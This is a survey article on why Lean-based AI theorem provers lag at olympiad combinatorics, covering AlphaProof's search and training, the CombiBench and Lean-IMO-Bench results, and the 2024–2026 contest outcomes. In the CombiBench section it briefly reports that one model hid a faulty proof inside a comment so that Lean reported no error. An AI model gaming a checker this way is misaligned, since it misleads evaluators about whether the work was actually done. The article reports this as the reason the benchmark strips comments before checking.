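# Why formal theorem provers have been weak at combinatorics

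## How formal provers work and what makes a problem combinatorial

A formal theorem prover is an AI system that writes mathematical proofs as computer code, in a language so strict that a small separate program can check every step. Most provers that attempt olympiad problems write in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. In 2024 and 2025, these systems solved far fewer problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements, than in algebra or number theory. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof solved every algebra and number theory problem but neither of the two combinatorics problems. In *MAGENTA*, Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) claim that a Lean system built from openly available models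 solved all six problems from the 2026 contest.

### Lean, Mathlib and tactics

A statement in Lean is a piece of code, and so is its proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper that describes AlphaProof, explain that a finished proof is a data structure, the proof term, which encodes the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. Lean's kernel, the small trusted part of the program, checks that term. How anybody arrived at the term makes no difference to the check: a neural network can guess wildly a million times, and the one guess that the kernel accepts is a proof. (Lean is still software and can have bugs. In 2026 a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an old open problem about whole numbers, turned out to rest on one, which the developers then fixed.)

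Almost everyone writes Lean proofs with tactics instead of writing proof terms by hand. Tactics are commands that each carry out one step while Lean builds the matching piece of the term. Between steps, Lean displays the proof state, which lists the available assumptions and what remains to be proved. The following complete proof, adapted from Lean's official tutorial, shows that if a and b hold, then "a and b and a" holds.

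```
theorem tiny (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro
  · exact ha
  · apply And.intro
    · exact hb
    · exact ha
```

The top line is the statement. It introduces two propositions, a and b, and names the assumptions that they are true `ha` and `hb`. The goal comes after the last colon, and `by` marks the start of the tactics. The proof state now has two assumptions and one goal. To prove an "and", one proves each half, so `apply And.intro` replaces the goal with two smaller ones, a and "b and a". `exact ha` closes the first using the assumption `ha`. The second `apply And.intro` splits "b and a" in the same way, and the last two lines close the two halves. No goals remain, and the kernel checks the result. Without the final line, one goal would remain and Lean would report an error.

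Real proofs rely heavily on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems built by volunteers. By May 2025 it held over 210,000 theorems and 100,000 definitions, and a tactic can cite any of them. Some tactics also call an automatic procedure that does the work of many small steps. *Mathematics in Lean*, a textbook, gives an example in its proof that m × n is even whenever n is even. The proof first unpacks the assumption as n = 2k. Then `use m * k` proposes m × k as the number whose double is m × n. After a substitution, `ring`, a tactic that proves routine algebraic identities, finishes the proof. The proof's one small idea is in the `use` line, because `ring` can confirm that m × k works but whoever writes the proof has to supply it.

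### Three jobs in one

"Solving a problem formally" covers three tasks: writing the statement in Lean, finding the answer and the idea behind the proof, and writing a proof that the checker accepts. Reports of results often don't distinguish between them.

Lean's kernel certifies that a proof establishes the Lean statement, but it can't check whether that statement means the same thing as the original problem. Leang and colleagues therefore call their system's output a "soft certificate", which is sound for the Lean statement but only as relevant to the original problem as the translation is faithful. When Hubert and colleagues went through miniF2F, a widely used set of high-school contest problems in Lean, they found statements that were false and others whose assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a prover can "solve" such a problem without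 doing any of the intended mathematics.

Many olympiad problems require the solver to find an answer, such as all functions with a given property or the smallest number that meets a condition, but a Lean theorem has to assert something definite. CombiBench is a collection of 100 combinatorics problems that Liu and colleagues formalized in 2025. According to *VERITAS* (2026), a paper on a proof-search system, 55 of them state a theorem to prove, and the other 45 leave a blank that the solver must fill before there is anything to prove. Even with the right value in the blank, the solver still has to work out why it is right.

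At the 2024 IMO, Google DeepMind split these jobs between people and two AI systems. Experts wrote the Lean statements by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, produced 500 candidate answers for each problem that needed one. The correct answer was always among them, even for one of the combinatorics problems that then went unproved. AlphaProof tried to refute the candidates, with ten minutes of search for each. According to Hubert and colleagues, it eliminated 99% of the wrong ones for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. The full proof attempts began after this step.

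Skill at proving problems in ordinary language does not guarantee skill at proving them in Lean. *LEAP* (2026) presents Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems with statements that Lean experts wrote and checked by hand. It distinguishes three tasks for the same problem: proving it in ordinary language, proving the Lean statement, and translating a finished ordinary-language proof into Lean. Gemini 3.1 Pro did substantially worse at proving the Lean statements than at proving the problems in ordinary language, especially on the harder half of the set.

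### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

AlphaProof treats proving as a single-player game in which each position is a proof state and each move is a tactic. Each move subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the proof state as text and outputs a handful of tactics to try and an estimate of how many steps remain.

Hubert and colleagues illustrate a move with the tactic `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`, which gives the name p to the smallest prime factor of n! + 1 (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). The classical proof that for every n there is a larger prime begins with this step, and it is short enough to follow through the search by hand.

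1. The search starts at the root, where the state contains n and the goal "some prime is larger than n". The network proposes six tactics. Suppose that the `let` is among them, next to an induction on n and a few library lookups.
2. Lean runs all six. The search throws away any that fail, merges those that lead to the same state, and keeps the survivors as branches. The network's estimate of the distance to a finished proof becomes the value of the state.
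3. The next round starts again from the root, follows the most promising branch down to a state that the search has not yet opened, and opens it in the same way. The new estimate then travels back up the path and revises the score of every tactic on it.
4. Some rounds later, below the `let`, a tactic offers p as the prime in question. Two separate goals remain: p is prime, and p is larger than n. Both need a proof, so the search gives the pair the value of the harder one and favours that one when it chooses where to work.
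5. Mathlib supplies the fact that the smallest factor of a number other than 1 is prime. For the size of p, suppose that p were at most n. Then p would divide n!, and since it also divides n! + 1 it would divide 1, which is impossible. With both goals closed, Lean checks the complete proof once more from scratch.

"Most promising" has an exact meaning. In any given state the search picks the tactic a with the largest value of

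$$Q(a)+c\,\pi(a)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n(a)}.$$

Here n(a) is the number of times the search has tried tactic a in this state, and n is the total for all tactics in the state. The network assigns the tactic a probability π, and the weight c grows slowly with the number of visits. Q converts the estimated number of steps left in the proof into a score. A proof one step away scores 1, and with the discount of 0.99 that Hubert and colleagues used, a proof fifty steps away scores about 0.61. The other term grows as the search tries other tactics, which keeps the search from following one tactic forever.

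The temperature τ is 200, which flattens π almost completely. A tactic to which the network gives a probability of one half enters the formula at 0.997, and one with a probability of one in a thousand enters at 0.966. The network therefore influences the search mostly through its estimates of distance and its choice of which tactics to propose. The rule for widening the search gives a state a second batch of six tactics only after roughly 2,150 visits, while the standard evaluation runs allowed 4,000 rounds for an entire problem. If the one good tactic is missing from the first six, the search may well never try it in that state.

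### How AlphaProof learns

AlphaProof's network learned first from general text and code, then from human proofs in Mathlib, but it gained most of its skill through reinforcement learning, trial and error with a reward for success. In that stage it trained on about 80 million Lean statements, which a version of Gemini had translated from about a million problems written in ordinary language. Many translations were wrong, but this did limited harm because a mistranslated problem is still a Lean statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

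A program that Hubert and colleagues call the matchmaker assigns AlphaProof's training problems. It picks a statement, randomly selects whether to request a proof or a disproof, and sets a search budget that rises after failures. It favors statements that AlphaProof solves some of the time, and after eight attempts without a success it cuts a statement's weight in the draw to a tenth. Every proof or disproof that Lean confirms goes into the network's training data, but failed attempts do not. The network therefore learns from problems just within its reach, and learns nothing from types of problem that the search never solves.

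AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) on problems just beyond its reach. Gemini writes variants of the target problem: simpler cases, generalizations, possible lemmas, and analogous problems. A second program alters the assumptions and goals mechanically, and the most promising variants seed further rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of Lean statements around a single problem. A copy of the network then trains on them by the same loop, with the target included, until it proves the target or the budget runs out. Each of the three problems that AlphaProof solved at the 2024 IMO took two to three days of TTRL. The method presumably works only if some variants are both easy enough to solve and close enough to the target to help.

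### Provers that write whole proofs

Other systems do not use step-by-step search. Hubert and colleagues trace this approach to Baldur, in which a language model writes a complete proof at once, and to "draft, sketch and prove", in which an ordinary-language proof guides the formal one. Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover, both from 2025, alternate between prose explanation and Lean code. A system that reasons or drafts in ordinary language before it writes Lean is an informal-first prover.

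MAGENTA is a clear recent example because it gives each job to a separate component. A language model called the reasoner solves the problem in prose and states a final answer. A formaliser writes a Lean statement that asserts this answer. A judge, also a language model, compares the statement with the original problem and rejects it if, for example, an assumption is missing or a constant has changed. A prover then writes the Lean proof, using the prose solution as its plan.

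When Lean rejects the proof, the cause could be bad mathematics or bad code, and a second judge decides which. If the code is at fault, the prover uses the error message to try again; otherwise the problem goes back to the reasoner. Leang and colleagues show a case from AIME 2026, an American contest with numerical answers, where the reasoner's first solution contained π⁷ instead of the correct π⁶. Fixing the code could not have corrected that proof. The judge classified the error as mathematical, and the reasoner worked the problem again.

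AlphaProof's network, by contrast, takes only the current proof state as input. Any long-range plan must be implicit in its choice of the next tactic or emerge from the search.

### What counts as combinatorics

Olympiad combinatorics deals with finite arrangements. Common tasks are to count the arrangements, determine whether one with a certain property must exist, or work out which player wins a game. Others are to decide whether a set of points or squares can be coloured so that some pattern never appears, or whether a process on a board, such as moving counters or flipping lamps by fixed rules, ever stops. The problems need almost no theory, and a twelve-year-old can often understand them. The line between combinatorics and other subjects is not sharp. When Hubert and colleagues sorted 258 past IMO problems, excluding pure geometry, they used the official subject where one was recorded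 and experts' judgement elsewhere, and classified 77 as combinatorics.

The difference from algebra shows in two problems for which Hubert and colleagues printed AlphaProof's own proofs. The algebra problem is from the 2020 IMO. Four real numbers with a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 add up to 1, and one must prove that

$$(a+2b+3c+4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d<1.$$

The Lean statement is close to a symbol-for-symbol copy of the original. AlphaProof's proof uses two tactics. The first applies a standard Mathlib inequality between weighted geometric and arithmetic means to show that the product of powers is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second, `nlinarith`, is an automatic procedure for polynomial inequalities, and it proves the one that remains with a few cubes as hints.

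The combinatorics problem, from the 2002 Putnam contest for undergraduates, is to show that among any five points on a sphere, at least four lie in one hemisphere, including its edge. A person can prove this in three sentences. A great circle through two of the points divides the sphere into two hemispheres. Those two points lie on the edge of both hemispheres, so they belong to both. At least two of the other three points lie in the same hemisphere, which therefore contains at least four.

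AlphaProof found essentially this argument, but in Lean it fills more than thirty dense lines. Instead of drawing the great circle, the proof uses a zero determinant to get a direction perpendicular to the two chosen points. It then proves that "at least two lie on the same side" by splitting into cases according to which side each remaining point falls on, with a small count at the end of each case. Much of the formal proof was therefore spent on a step that a human reader accepts at a glance, although one pair of problems from different contests can't establish a general rule, and AlphaProof's proofs aren't optimized for elegance.

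The sphere is an easy example because Mathlib already has spheres and finite sets. An old puzzle needs more setup. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a plain 8 × 8 grid, and the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62. Stating this in Lean requires first defining a square, a domino and a covering. CombiBench's statements come with similar preambles, such as a definition of a magic square. The solution then needs a colouring that the problem doesn't mention. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every domino covers one black and one white square. But the two missing corners have the same colour, leaving 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no covering exists.

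The colouring is an auxiliary definition, an object that the solver makes up for one problem. Number theory proofs use these too, such as the p in the prime proof. But p is built from two functions that Mathlib already contains, whereas a combinatorial proof may need a colouring, a strategy or a measure of progress that the solver has to define from scratch and prove things about.

### How the IMO works

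The IMO began in 1959. Each country sends up to six students. Participating countries propose problems, a committee shortlists them, and a jury of the national team leaders chooses six from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The students sit two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. By custom, the last problem of each session (Problems 3 and 6) is the hardest.

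Each problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives that year's gold-medal threshold as 29 points, which 58 of 609 contestants reached. AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved one, for a total of 28 points. Geometry needed its own system because Mathlib then lacked the vocabulary to state many olympiad geometry problems. Comparisons of Lean provers by subject often leave geometry out for the same reason.

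A student might earn 2 or 3 points for an unfinished combinatorics proof, but a formal prover in practice gets either 7 points or none, because the kernel either accepts a proof or rejects it. The contest also has only six problems across four subjects, so one or two are combinatorics in a typical year, too few for a single contest to show how large the gap is.

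## The measured gap from 2024 to 2026

### Two missed problems in 2024

The gap became widely known when AlphaProof failed to prove the two combinatorics problems of the 2024 IMO, Problems 3 and 5. It proved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, and AlphaGeometry 2 proved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving its formal statement.

Problem 3 is about a list of positive whole numbers in which, from some point on, each entry counts how many times the entry before it has appeared so far. The task is to prove that either the entries in odd positions or those in even positions eventually repeat in a cycle. In Problem 5, a snail named Turbo tries to cross a board of 2024 rows and 2023 columns. The board hides 2022 monsters, one in every row except the first and last, with no two in the same column. A monster sends Turbo back to the start, and the task is to find how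 many attempts the best strategy needs in the worst case, which is only three.

Ranking the problems by human difficulty would not have predicted these two misses. AlphaProof proved Problem 6, which Google DeepMind describes as the hardest of the contest and which five of the 609 students solved. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, graded the two systems' solutions and gave each one full marks.

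Some later papers, such as *CombiBench* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), credit AlphaProof with solving four problems, but AlphaGeometry 2 solved one of them.

### AlphaProof on 258 past problems

Two misses could be bad luck. Formal-IMO, the set of 258 past IMO problems without pure geometry, gives a firmer measurement. According to Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, the company's staff wrote some of the Lean statements themselves and adapted others from miniF2F and from an archive that belongs to Mathlib. (Even the English wording took some care, because the copies of IMO problems that circulate online often contradict each other.)

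Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on this set with four compute budgets, measured in time on a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks. A budget of 500 TPU-days is equivalent to one chip working on one problem for more than sixteen months, or many chips for a shorter time. The two smaller budgets cover only the tree search, while the two larger ones add TTRL, the further training on variants of the target problem.

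| Compute per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics | Algebra's lead over combinatorics | Number theory's lead over combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 33.6 points | 27.4 points |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 39.6 points | 47.8 points |
| 50 TPU-days, with TTRL | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 50.3 points | 52.7 points |
| 500 TPU-days, with TTRL | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 52.3 points | 55.4 points |

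As the budget grows 360,000-fold from the top row to the bottom, algebra's lead over combinatorics in points grows by more than half, and number theory's doubles. The combinatorics rates correspond to about nine of the set's 77 combinatorics problems solved at the smallest budget and about sixteen at the largest.

Measured as a ratio, the gap changed little. AlphaProof solved algebra problems at 4.0 times the rate of combinatorics problems with 2 TPU-minutes, and at 3.6 times with 500 TPU-days. For number theory the ratio went from 3.4 to 3.7, with a peak of 4.5 at 12 TPU-hours. Ratios favor the weak subject, because a score of 20.3% has room to double and a score of 72.6% does not. Combinatorics nearly doubled, which is why compute appears by this measure to have helped all three subjects about equally.

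Comparing the share of problems left unsolved avoids that difficulty. With the extra compute, that share fell by half in algebra (from 55.2% to 27.4%), by three fifths in number theory, and by a tenth in combinatorics.

Each tenfold increase in AlphaProof's compute added an average of 5.0 points in algebra, 6.7 in number theory and 1.6 in combinatorics. The last tenfold increase added 2.7 points in combinatorics. If that pace continued, which is not a safe assumption, AlphaProof would need nine more tenfold increases, or a billion times the compute, to reach in combinatorics the score it had in algebra after two minutes.

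More compute can still help in a subject where the starting score is low. Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on a set of Putnam problems, for which they report no combinatorics scores. Geometry started at 4.3% with two minutes of compute, well below where combinatorics started on formal-IMO. It reached 39.5% with twelve TPU-hours, and scored 30% and 35% with the two TTRL budgets. Linear algebra rose from 16.5% to 38.9% over the full range of compute. The Putnam problems differ from the IMO's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but combinatorics never improved as sharply as geometry did here.

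### CombiBench

For years, the standard tests for Lean provers could not have revealed their weakness at combinatorics. Liu and colleagues examined four of these tests and found no combinatorics in miniF2F, FIMO or ProofNet, so a prover could top the miniF2F rankings without having proved a combinatorial theorem. PutnamBench, a large collection of undergraduate contest problems, had fewer than thirty combinatorics problems, around 4% of its total.

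Kimina-Prover Preview, a model with 72 billion parameters, led those rankings in the spring of 2025, solving 80.7% of miniF2F's test problems. It solved 7 of the 100 problems in CombiBench.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because miniF2F contains many routine high-school exercises and CombiBench allowed only sixteen attempts per problem. Still, CombiBench problems vary in difficulty. Ten are easy problems from Hackmath, a school mathematics website. Another 42 are exercises from Richard Brualdi's textbook *Introductory Combinatorics*, three picked at random from each of its fourteen chapters. Another 36 are from the IMO and include every combinatorics problem set since 2000, except one from 2004 that depends on a picture. The remaining 12 come from other contests and from IMO shortlists. A prover that could solve only the school and textbook problems would score 52 out of 100.

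The rules deal with a problem that arises only when a question asks for an answer as well as a proof. One of the textbook exercises asks for the number of ways to arrange the numbers from 1 to 8 so that no even number is in its natural position. The Lean statement has a blank for this number. A prover should fill in 24,024 and prove that this is the count. But it could also fill in a Lean expression that means "the number of such arrangements", which would reduce the theorem to the claim that the count equals itself.

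Liu and colleagues therefore compare what the model puts in the blank with the known answer. If the two don't match as written, they use two standard tactics to try to prove them equal. If the tactics fail, the model may prove the equality itself in at most 42 characters, which is enough to show that 10/20 equals 1/2 but too short to do the real work of solving the problem.

The code must also compile, leave the given statement unchanged, add no new axioms, and contain no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The evaluation deletes all comments before these checks because one model had put a faulty proof inside a comment, where Lean ignored it and reported no error.

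The best score in the original test was seven problems solved, whether or not the model received the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved three or four, the other general-purpose models solved at most two, and three smaller models trained specially for Lean solved none.

Some of the successes were also on easy problems or relied on brute force. Of the three Gemini proofs that Liu and colleagues print, one shows that no 2 × 2 magic square exists. If the first row and the first column have the same sum, the two entries they don't share must be equal, but a magic square's entries must all differ. The argument is elementary, yet every other model in the test failed to prove the result. Another problem asks how many three-element subsets of the numbers from 1 to 20 contain no two neighbours. Gemini's proof is a single tactic, `native_decide`, which has the computer go through all 1,140 subsets and count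 the 816 that qualify. Lean accepts this as a proof, but the method doesn't work when the problem has a general n in place of 20, as olympiad problems usually do.

Later scores are higher but still low. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, also from 2025, solved 12 of the 77 problems its developers tested it on. VERITAS, which ran on a small model in 2026, solved 17 of the 55 problems that state a theorem outright, and most of those 17 were textbook exercises. These scores come from smaller and older models and don't show the limits of the systems that entered contests from late 2025 on.

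### The 2025 contests

The 2025 IMO again had two combinatorics problems. In Problem 1, n lines cover a triangular array of grid points, and the solver must find how many of them can be "sunny", meaning parallel neither to an axis nor to the line x + y = 0. In Problem 6, the solver must find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid to leave exactly one square uncovered in every row and column.

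Two Lean provers published results: Seed-Prover, from ByteDance, and Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic. Each ended with five of the six problems, with the help of a separate geometry engine for Problem 2, and neither proved Problem 6. Both have a Lean proof of Problem 1. Seed-Prover had only four complete solutions when the contest's deadline for AI entries passed, and its proof of Problem 1 came afterwards. Harmonic published Aristotle's proofs within weeks of the contest. So the score in combinatorics had gone from zero out of two to one out of two, and the one was the problem in the slot that the IMO traditionally gives to something approachable. (Problem 6 also defeated the ordinary-language models that reached gold-medal scores that year.)

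Lean results from different laboratories can be hard to compare because each laboratory may start from its own translation of the problems. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, offered a common set of Lean statements and wrote that anyone who reported results without using some shared version deserved criticism for evading comparison. He also pointed out that all five problems outside geometry asked the solver to determine an answer. For such problems, the translator has to decide how to include the answer in the Lean statement, and a careless choice can give away part of the solution.

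AxiomProver, a Lean system from the start-up Axiom Math, changed expectations in December 2025 by proving all twelve problems on that year's Putnam exam, eight before the exam ended and four in the following days. The best student scored 110 out of 120, and the median score was 2. Two of the problems, A3 and A5, are plainly combinatorial. Axiom's staff recall in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) that many engineering teams had more or less given up on combinatorics, and that they themselves had not thought A3 was within reach.

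A3 is a game in which Alice and Bob take turns changing a string of n digits that starts as all zeros. Alice goes first. A move raises or lowers one digit by 1. Every digit must stay at 0, 1 or 2, and no string may occur twice. A player who cannot move loses. There are 3ⁿ strings, so searching all possible games is infeasible even for modest n, and a solution must cover every n.

Bob wins without needing to think ahead. Whatever string Alice leaves, he switches its first nonzero digit from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. This rule sorts all the strings except the starting one into pairs. After each of Bob's moves, either both strings or neither have been used in every pair. Alice therefore has to start a new pair each turn, and Bob can always reply with the other string in that pair. The strings eventually run out, leaving Alice without a move.

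Axiom's staff admit to some luck here. The strategy is so simple that the proof has almost nothing to keep track of and never has to branch through the possible games. Even so, the Lean proof took 165 minutes and runs to 1,333 lines and 78 theorems, compared with 652 lines and 23 theorems for A1, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*.

A5 went less smoothly. It fixes a pattern of rises and falls, considers all the orderings of the numbers from 1 to n that follow the pattern, and asks which patterns allow the most orderings. (The answer is the patterns that alternate, up, down, up, down.) Axiom's mathematicians and AxiomProver had the same idea, which is to cut an ordering at its largest or smallest number. Suppose that the largest number is in position k. There are

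$$\binom{n-1}{k-1}$$

ways to choose which of the other numbers go to its left, and from then on the left and right pieces have nothing to do with each other. Each is a shorter ordering with a shorter pattern, so one can work upwards from small cases. On paper the argument takes a couple of paragraphs. AxiomProver's version has 2,054 lines and took 518 minutes, longer than the six hours of the exam itself.

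Two other Lean systems have since proved all twelve problems: Numina-Lean-Agent, a general coding agent, and LEAP, the system from the paper that introduced Lean-IMO-Bench. According to *LEAP*, all three systems took longest on A5. It accounts for 122 of LEAP's 822 minutes and 2,040 of Numina-Lean-Agent's 3,889, while A3 took them 34 and 44 minutes. These times don't rank the systems fairly because the hardware and underlying models differ. Two weaker systems proved A3 but not A5: Aristotle, which proved nine of the twelve problems with two attempts at each, and Hilbert, an open-source system that proved four. Both problems are combinatorics, but A3 was among the more manageable on the exam and A5 was the hardest, so the subject label alone is a poor guide to how a Lean prover will do.

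Outsiders can check the Putnam result more easily than most claims of this kind. Zhao (2026) wrote in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, on the Lean community's forum, that the published proofs are said to have passed SafeVerify, a tool that compares a finished proof with the Lean statement it is supposed to prove. The files are public, so anyone with Lean can rerun the check.

### The claims for the 2026 IMO

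Axiom claims a full 42 points, in Lean, for the 2026 IMO, a score that only seven of the 666 students achieved. Leang and colleagues in effect claim the same score for MAGENTA. Problem 3, in one of the two slots for the hardest problems, is a combinatorial game, so these claims go beyond anything a Lean prover had achieved at earlier IMOs.

How much combinatorics the contest contained depends partly on how one classifies Problem 1. In it, Confucius repeatedly replaces two integers on a blackboard with new ones, and the task is to prove that, whatever he chooses, the process stops with exactly one integer greater than 1 (IMO, 2026). A process that must stop is typical of combinatorics, but the replacement rule uses greatest common divisors and least common multiples, which belong to number theory. The last problem is clearly number theory, where even AlphaProof was strong. In *IMO 2026 Solution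 Notes*, Chen (2026) describes a sequence in which each new term is the smallest larger number that shares a factor with every earlier term, and the task is to show that the steps eventually repeat. A prover could therefore get full marks without solving a combinatorics problem in the last position, as it would have had to in 2025.

The outside evidence for Axiom's score is weaker than the headline figure suggests. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four AI systems, including Axiom's, and awarded each 42 points. According to *Premieră mondială* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, agents built on Anthropic's language model Claude did the grading. The IMO's organisers graded the entries of two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, but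 not those in Das's test.

The lack of human graders matters less for a Lean proof than for a written solution, but it leaves open whether the six Lean statements match the contest problems. A mismatch is a particular risk for a game, because the translator has to define the positions, the legal moves, what a strategy may depend on and when a player has won, and a mistake in any of these can make the theorem much easier to prove. A Lean expert could settle the question by reading the six statements. A language model's approval, which MAGENTA also relies on, is weaker evidence.

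### LEAP by subject

Another weakness of contest announcements as evidence is that a company will publicize full marks but may not disclose its prover's failure on Problem 3. A benchmark report that lists failures by subject is more informative, and *LEAP*, from June 2026, contains the best one for strong systems.

LEAP runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has had no special training as a Lean prover. Given a goal, the system drafts a proof in ordinary language and tries to turn it into Lean, revising whenever Lean reports an error. If that fails, it splits the goal into lemmas and repeats the process on each. It keeps every lemma in a shared store, so it can reuse results proved in one attempt in later ones.

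Lean-IMO-Bench has a Basic half, with problems up to medium IMO difficulty, and an Advanced half that reaches the hardest IMO level. The table shows the number of problems solved with two attempts each, converted from percentages. It leaves out geometry, where no system solved more than one problem in either half.

| System | Basic: algebra | Basic: number theory | Basic: combinatorics | Advanced: algebra | Advanced: number theory | Advanced: combinatorics |
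|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 8 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent (with Claude Opus 4.5) | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 8 |
| Aristotle | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 8 |
| Hilbert | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 8 |

With geometry included, LEAP's totals are 83.3% on the Basic half and 56.7% on the Advanced half.

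On the Basic half, the old weakness in combinatorics has disappeared for the three strongest systems. All three proved every combinatorics problem, and Aristotle and Numina-Lean-Agent did better there than in algebra.

On the Advanced half, LEAP proved every problem in algebra and number theory but only two of the eight in combinatorics. With so few problems, its true success rate in combinatorics could be anywhere between about 3% and 65%. But the contrast between the subjects is too sharp for chance. If LEAP's six failures had fallen at random among these 22 problems, all six would have landed in combinatorics about once in 2,700 tries. Aristotle did poorly on the whole Advanced half, and its single success in combinatorics is not clearly out of line with its five elsewhere.

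A variant of LEAP without the shared store solved six Advanced problems in algebra, four in number theory and two in combinatorics. Adding the store raised algebra to eight and number theory to six, but left combinatorics at two. As in AlphaProof's table, though at a much higher level, a change that clearly helped in other areas did little or nothing for the hard combinatorics problems.

The eight Advanced combinatorics problems may be harder than the eight in algebra, since nobody matched the subjects for difficulty. At least one of the combinatorics problems can't be very hard, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro proved it without any of LEAP's machinery. It was the only Advanced problem the model proved that way, with 128 attempts at each.

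### Whether "persistent" is still the right word

AlphaProof, as Hubert and colleagues describe it, still failed to solve four fifths of the combinatorics problems even after an enormous increase in compute. The smaller provers tested on CombiBench were also weak at combinatorics. LEAP, Numina-Lean-Agent and Aristotle no longer have this weakness at medium olympiad difficulty, but LEAP and Numina-Lean-Agent still had it on hard problems in the middle of 2026.

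It is still unclear how strong AxiomProver and MAGENTA are at combinatorics. If their results at the 2026 IMO stand, both solved a hard problem about a combinatorial game that AlphaProof would very probably have missed, but one problem can't establish a success rate. If several laboratories each try a problem with a prover that solves a quarter of hard combinatorics problems, as LEAP did, at least one is likely to succeed. Results by subject for either system on the Advanced half of Lean-IMO-Bench would be much better evidence than another perfect score.

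## The view that formalization is the obstacle

One explanation for the gap is that combinatorics is harder to translate into Lean than other subjects are. The difficulty could lie in stating the problem, when a description of a board or a game has to be written as code, or in the proof, when an argument that convinces a reader in a few sentences takes a thousand lines. Much of the evidence comes from people who have done such translations by hand.

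### Design decisions

Chang (2025), in *Do AI Models Struggle with Combinatorics?*, asked on the Lean community's forum why AlphaProof had missed both combinatorics problems at the 2024 IMO. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and one of Lean's best-known users, replied that a number theory question usually has one natural statement in Lean. For a question about an animal crossing a board with hidden dangers, he said, the translator has to make design decisions, and some of these might make certain proofs much more inconvenient.

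By contrast, the first problem of the same contest requires few decisions to formalize, because Mathlib already has sums, rounding and divisibility. It asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a forum discussion opened by Wieser (2024), a reader sketched the Lean version in a few short lines.

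According to Liu and colleagues, almost every IMO-level problem in CombiBench took more than 3 hours to state in Lean, and some took more than 8. More than half of the benchmark's statements are longer than 10 lines, more than a quarter are longer than 20, and the longest has 67. Every statement in miniF2F and FIMO is at most 15 lines long.

The translator also has to decide whether to define the board, the moves and the strategies separately or put everything in the theorem statement. Google DeepMind did the latter, stating each problem as a single theorem with no auxiliary definitions. In the discussion that Chang started, Joseph Myers wrote that this certainly makes combinatorics problems harder to state. He was less sure that it makes them harder to solve, and suspected that TTRL partly makes up for the disadvantage of writing a proof as one block instead of many lemmas. Myers has also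 published suggested rules for such choices, partly because he was dissatisfied with the lack of documented ones, as he explains in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*.

### The snail and the monsters

Problem 5 of the 2024 IMO, one of the two that AlphaProof missed, shows how many decisions formalizing a board game can require. Turbo the snail must get past hidden monsters, which stand in different columns, one in every row except the first and last. He may start each attempt on any square of the first row, moves between squares that share a side, and remembers what he has found. With the best strategy, he needs at most three attempts.

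The official solution, which the Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q5* follows, is short.

Two attempts are not enough because Turbo can hit a monster on both. The first square he enters in row 2 may contain that row's monster. On his second attempt, the first square he enters in row 3 may also contain a monster. He steps down to it from a square in row 2 that had no monster, so the two monsters are in different columns, as the rules require.

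To get through in three attempts, Turbo uses the first to walk along row 2 until he finds its monster. His next move depends on where the monster is.

1. If the monster is in column c, away from both edges, the rest of column c is safe. Turbo only has to get into that column below the monster. He goes down column c − 1 to row 3, steps right into column c, and walks straight down. The only danger is a monster in row 3 of column c − 1. If he meets one, row 3 has no other monster, so on his third attempt he goes around the other side.
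2. If the monster is in column 1, Turbo walks down a staircase. He starts at the top of column 2, then goes one square down, one right, one down, one right, and so on towards the bottom right corner. If he meets no monster, he is through. Otherwise he meets one in some row r. On his third attempt he follows the staircase only as far as row r − 1, column r − 1, and steps down into row r, to the left of the monster. He walks along row r to column 1, which is safe because the row has only one monster. The only monster in column 1 is above him in row 2, so he can walk straight down.
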